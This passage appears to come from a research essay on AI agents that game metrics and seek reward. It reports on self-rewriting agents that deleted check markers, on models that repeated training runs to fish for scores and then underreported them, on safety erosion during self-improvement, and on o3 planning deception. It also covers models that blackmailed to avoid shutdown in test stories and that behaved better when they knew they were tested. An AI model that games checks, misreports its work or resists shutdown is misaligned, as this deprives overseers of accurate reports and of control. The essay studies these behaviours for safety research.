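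After 80 rewrites, the agent's success rate had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, another benchmark, it rose from 14% to 38%. On all of Polyglot, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. That gain is nearly a third smaller, so the difference was probably due to luck or overfitting on the 50 tasks.

Other held-out tests support this. The agent that developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score, although it had never used Polyglot. The agent that developed on Polyglot also improved on SWE-bench, but only from 20% to 24.5%.

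#### The deleted markers

In a side experiment, a self-rewriting agent changed the measure used to test it. The agent's language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes made up the use of a software tool, including the results, without running the tool. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the agent could fix this. The agent's code put a special marker in the record whenever a tool really ran. A checking program then searched the model's own text for markers, because a marker there would mean the model had imitated a tool.

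One version got a perfect score of 2 after two rewrites. It had deleted the code that produced the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the checking program had nothing to find even though the underlying problem remained. Another version made real progress but scored 1.67, so a loop that kept the highest score would have kept the version that broke the check. The researchers had to read the rewritten code to discover this, and scoring more tasks with the same checking program wouldn't have helped.

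It is hard to tell whether the agent meant to cheat. A comment in the new code describes the edit as a switch to a "structured format," which sounds like ordinary tidying, and the agent couldn't see the checking program. But Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of hacking was more frequent when agents could see the program, though they give no counts. That suggests some agents were using what they knew about the check, which would support the aim claim.

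Later systems leave less of the process fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, covers Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools during a task. Being able to edit its procedure doesn't necessarily give an agent access to its score. But when an agent changes while it works, people have less opportunity to inspect each version before it acts, and the researchers found the deleted markers by inspection.

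### Damage that the score leaves out

Even a real improvement can have harmful side effects that nobody is measuring. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let agents improve at ordinary tasks, then gave them safety tests that had played no part in the improvement and that the agents could not alter.

One coding agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. It then wrote itself lessons from three rounds of programming problems, and with those lessons in its prompt, it refused 54.4%. In another experiment, software spent 20 rounds looking for the arrangement of steps that solved the most coding problems. The winning arrangement had a refusal rate of 5.6%, down from 36.3%. This arrangement, which looked harmless, wrote three answers and tended to pick the most detailed one. The most detailed answer to a malicious request is often the most dangerous.

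As at Facebook, a metric improved while something it didn't measure got worse, which supports the gaming claim. This isn't overfitting, because the agents may really have become better programmers, and testing them on new programming problems wouldn't have revealed anything wrong. There is also no sign that an agent wanted to write harmful code.

#### A lesson about refunds

Shao and colleagues also simulated a customer service agent with a memory of its past conversations and customer ratings. It behaved safely for the first 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. It seems to have learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and by round 60 it was behaving much worse on a separate set of ten test requests. This was one simulated run, but it suggests that a single lucky success can lead an agent to exploit a weak measure.

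In a larger experiment, researchers gave seven models a memory of past successes and failures in sales, customer service, medicine or finance. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did what had worked before, even though this was worse for the user or the business. In one case, an agent that remembered good ratings for reassuring patients told someone who had been shot to breathe deeply. Without the memories, none of the models made unsafe choices.

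The experiment suggests that a record of past results can lead a model to make unsafe choices it would otherwise avoid. Because the researchers wrote these memories, it can't show how often agents would learn such lessons in real use. Telling the models that the memories were only for reference reduced unsafe choices from 71.8% to 51.4% on average. So for an agent like YouTube's, a sentence in the prompt about what users should get from the site may not be enough.

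### Fishing for a good result

Two recent models exploited noise on purpose. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a new method for the last stage of training a language model. Epoch AI compared their results with those of a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen.

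After struggling to make progress, both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score. The transcripts show that both recognized this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints."

The statistics are the same as in the KEEP ratchet, but here the models knew what they were doing, so these runs support both the aim claim and the gaming claim. Owen and Bye are more cautious because they can't tell how much of the behavior was intentional cheating and how much was confusion or incoherence. Their caution is reasonable about the models' motives in general, but confusion is a poor explanation for the remark about fishing.

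In their written reports, Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol didn't mention them. Both described their methods in detail, although the methods did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on. After the researchers excluded the repeats and adjusted for training time, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's produced no improvement. An executive who relied on the reports would have thought both projects had succeeded. At Facebook, by contrast, the staff reported the bad news and the executives declined to act on it. If agents write the reports, the people who could act on bad news may never receive it.

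Repeated measurement is a good defense against fishing. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest in which agents try to train an image classifier as fast as possible. The researchers ran each solution 200 times, which makes the random error about 14 times smaller than in a single run. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both beat the record solution they started from, but mostly by trimming spare time from its training schedule. Repeated runs can show that a gain is real, but someone still has to judge whether it is interesting.

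### How often agents hack

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) reported that models exploited bugs in METR's scoring code and subverted the setup of its tasks, even though they disavowed such cheating when asked.

Clear instructions seem to help more now in preventing hacking. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 work on 13 machine learning tasks to build HackBench, a collection of hacked research runs. In early trials, the agents rarely hacked if the instructions explicitly prohibited it. The collection contains 41 runs with natural hacks, which were of only a few types, such as fabricating results or reporting only the luckiest runs. It leaves out honest runs, so the figure of 41 doesn't show how often the agents hacked.

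In a test by the security company Gray Swan, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated far less than their competitors. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the rates across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time. Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8% of the time. Because the rates differ so much, a firm's choice of model could matter as much as its choice of metric.

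But a model may behave better when it knows it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs in an environment designed to tempt it. When the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior, the figure fell to 7%. The author calls these results very tentative because they came from a couple of days' work. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader. It moved an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the grader timed, and tuned its solution to the grader's examples.

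## Tests of whether trained models aim at the score itself

A model that cheats on a research task may not care about its score. Training could have taught it a narrow habit, such as marking difficult software tests to be skipped, without the model considering how its work would be graded. And a model that thinks constantly about grading will behave well as long as the grader rewards good behavior. So counting how often models cheat can't settle whether they aim at the score itself, and the human-run cases have no bearing on that question.

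If an agent has aims, they probably come mostly from the company that trained its language model. Meta's and Kuaishou's agents learn through their memory and instructions, while the language model stays fixed. A firm that puts such a model in charge of its A/B tests therefore gets any aims the model has, as well as its skills.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, set out to measure these aims in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behavior depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its work. In one of their examples, the model answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number but a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even ones.

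Models tend to recognize the simplest test, which is to state the grader's preference in the prompt and see whether they follow it. When GPT-5.5 had to choose between the coding style users preferred and the one the grader preferred, it guessed that this was a test and picked the users' style. Another model picked the users' style because it thought graders would reward that choice.

The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it further on thousands of documents they had generated, such as news articles, training manuals and transcripts of staff meetings, that treated an invented fact as true. For example, the invented fact might be that a grader gives higher marks to code that builds lists with "comprehensions," a compact one-line form, than to code that uses longer loops. None of the documents described an AI acting on the invented fact, so the model had no behavior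 to copy.

A belief about the grader isn't enough by itself, because a model that learns that the grader likes comprehensions may conclude that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake. So the documents also gave a second party the opposite preference. This party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control that the model had little reason to care about, an invented European law. The researchers then trained another copy of the model on documents with the two preferences swapped, and calculated

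gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users want loops) − (rate when the grader wants loops and users want comprehensions)

The gap is positive if the model sides with the grader, negative if it sides with users, and zero if it ignores both.

To check the method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers blame weak training of that version, which is plausible because the original model already favored the grader. Still, the result means the method may overstate the grader's influence in some settings.

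### What changed with more training

The main experiment used o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI had saved checkpoints, versions of the model from successive points in its training, during a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. The researchers made 36 copies of each of four checkpoints, one for each combination of a pair of parties, one of three features of coding style, and one of two directions.

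Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The increase was clear on some sets and uncertain on others, including the one closest to ordinary programming work. In conflicts between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, which party they sided with changed comparatively little, so greater responsiveness to everyone's wishes can't alone explain the shift toward the grader.

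Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewarded finishing multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by 68 at the late one. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

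The 9% is more informative than the 87%. The 87% could reflect a habit of finishing tasks no matter what, because the late checkpoint broke its promise at a similar rate before it read any documents. But such a habit would not explain why the rate fell to 9% when the model read that the grader rewarded honesty, especially since, according to the same documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished.

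One reasonable reading of the coding style results is that the model followed the grader in order to serve the company, which built the grader and may have put its real wishes into it. This reading fits the honesty results less well. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure, reasoned that its answers were usually graded on whether the tests passed, and planned what it called "explicit deception." The researchers chose this transcript because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often the model reasoned this way.

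They also tested two models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained both. The average gap in favor of the grader on comprehensions rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing them wouldn't explain why the models also changed how they wrote lists. Being rewarded for cheating seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general.

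### How far this applies to released models

The o3 checkpoints never had the safety training that OpenAI gave the released model. The study therefore shows what reinforcement learning can do to a model, but not how much of that effect safety training later removes. It also covers a single training run and mostly short tasks, whereas an agent that runs A/B tests may work for weeks.

The direct evidence on released models is mixed. The 33-point gap in the original gpt-oss-120b suggests that a model can favor its grader after release, at least on coding style. The 2-point gap in Kimi K2.5 suggests that the effect varies widely, although Kimi may have had little reason to care about an OpenAI grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not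 find the effect. This was a course project, and Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, so the null result could mean that Olmo doesn't seek reward or that the training failed to instill the new beliefs. It is still a reason not to assume that every training run has the same effect as o3's.

Other evidence concerns whether models think about graders at all. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8 contained internal signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. Suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training. In August 2026, METR investigated OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems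 during a security test, and concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the scoring worked.

### Why varied training might favor aiming at the score

It isn't obvious why training would favor an interest in the grader over a habit if both earn full marks. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) argue that how common a pattern of thought ends up being depends on two factors: the extent to which it leads to behavior that gets it selected, and how likely it was to arise in the first place.

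Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, puts arguments like this in measurable terms. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training will favor strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

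A small example, much simpler than the framework, shows why. Suppose a model divides its training equally among *K* environments. In each one, it can succeed through a local habit that works only there, which it starts out using with probability *p*. It can also succeed by working out what the grader wants, which works everywhere and which it starts out doing with probability *q*. Everything else fails. In basic reinforcement learning, a strategy grows stronger in proportion to how often the model uses it and how much better than average it does. Each local habit gets practice in only one environment, but the shared strategy gets practice in all of them. At the start, therefore,

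(growth of the shared strategy) / (growth of a local habit) = *Kq*/*p*

If *p* is 10% and *q* is 0.1%, the ratio reaches 1 at 100 environments, which is the turning point. With ten environments, the ratio is 0.1 and the local habits dominate. With 1,000, the ratio is 10 and the shared strategy eventually takes over, although it began 100 times rarer.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay with a more detailed toy model, similarly concludes that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant, however rare it is at the start. In its model, the variety needed grows roughly as a power of how rare reward-seeking is initially.

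The example leaves out real skill, an important competitor to reward-seeking. Careful debugging and arithmetic also work in many environments, so variety favors them too. Variety gives reward-seeking an advantage over narrow habits, but not necessarily over doing the task well. Reward-seeking has an advantage over honest work only where the grader makes mistakes that a model can exploit.

Apollo Research reports that it verified the framework empirically across reinforcement learning pipelines. The o3 experiment is broadly consistent with the framework but doesn't test the prediction about variety, because it compared different amounts of training rather than different levels of variety. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model for the same time, one in ten environments and the other in 1,000, and then measure the grader gap in each.

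If the prediction is right, the firms' record is a worse guide to language agents, because AI companies train those agents on many different tasks. Facebook trained its ranking models for one task, so a general strategy of finding out what a grader rewards would not have helped them.

### Whether training can give a model better aims

Companies also train their models to behave well, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that some ways of doing this work much better than others. The researchers worked at Anthropic with older Claude models, which had sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional story to avoid being shut down. They mainly measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three such stories, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

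| Added training | Amount | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar stories in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of stories, with the AI explaining its values | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of these | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations advising people on ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

For the conversations row, Claude was trained on conversations in which a person faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice. This training still changed what Claude did when it faced a dilemma itself. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without this step, the rate was 19%.

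In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit of this kind of training persisted through later reinforcement learning.

However, the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, so it pushed in the same direction as the earlier training. A selection loop that rewards watch time may push the other way. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to reduce the risk that a model learns to reward hack in environments that encourage it.

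They also found that success on a test can be misleading. Training on stories like those in the test made models misbehave less often on it but did not improve results on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to benefit from the newer methods.

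Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' account, since the first approach they tried also generalized poorly. But Anthropic had already been using the better methods for several models when Lindsey wrote this, so those methods evidently haven't solved the problem.

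The good results could also arise if a reward-seeking model learned from ethical conversations that graders reward ethical answers, and so gave them wherever it suspected a grader. Such a model would do well on the stories and perhaps on the audits. One could check this by measuring the grader gap before and after the training. The gap should shrink if the training changed the model's aims, and stay the same if it only taught the model what graders reward. In the second case, the model should also become dishonest again once it believes that the grader rewards dishonesty.

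### Telling an aim from the effects of selection

The same method could be adapted for an agent that runs A/B tests. Suppose a firm's agent has spent months raising the number of comments on a site, which its score has counted so far. The firm makes two copies of the agent and gives them opposite beliefs about what the score now counts and what users want. It then asks each copy for its next proposal, before either has run a trial under the new scoring.

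| What drives the agent | Told that the score counts saved posts and users want discussion | Told that the score counts comments and users want posts worth saving |
|---|---|---|
| Habits left by past selection | More comments | More comments |
| The score | More saved posts | More comments |
| What users want | More comments | More saved posts |

It takes both copies' answers to tell the three kinds of agent apart. In the first column, an agent with old habits gives the same answer as one that cares about users, and in the second, it gives the same answer as one that aims at the score. Asking before any new trials rules out further selection as the explanation, and telling both copies that the firm wants what is good for users rules out mere obedience.

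An agent that seems to want a high score for its own sake might want something slightly different. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take several similar motivations just as seriously, and that these carry different risks. For example, an agent might want a high score only because it wants to be the version the firm keeps. To tell these two motives apart, the firm could announce a final round whose scores will not affect which version it keeps. An agent that cares about the score itself would still try to raise it, but one that cares only about being kept would have no reason to.

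Changing the metric often, as firms may be tempted to do in response to metric gaming, would make old habits useless. It would also favor any agent that finds out what the new metric counts and adapts immediately. A loop that kept the best performers through many changes could end up selecting for agents that aim at the score, whatever it is.
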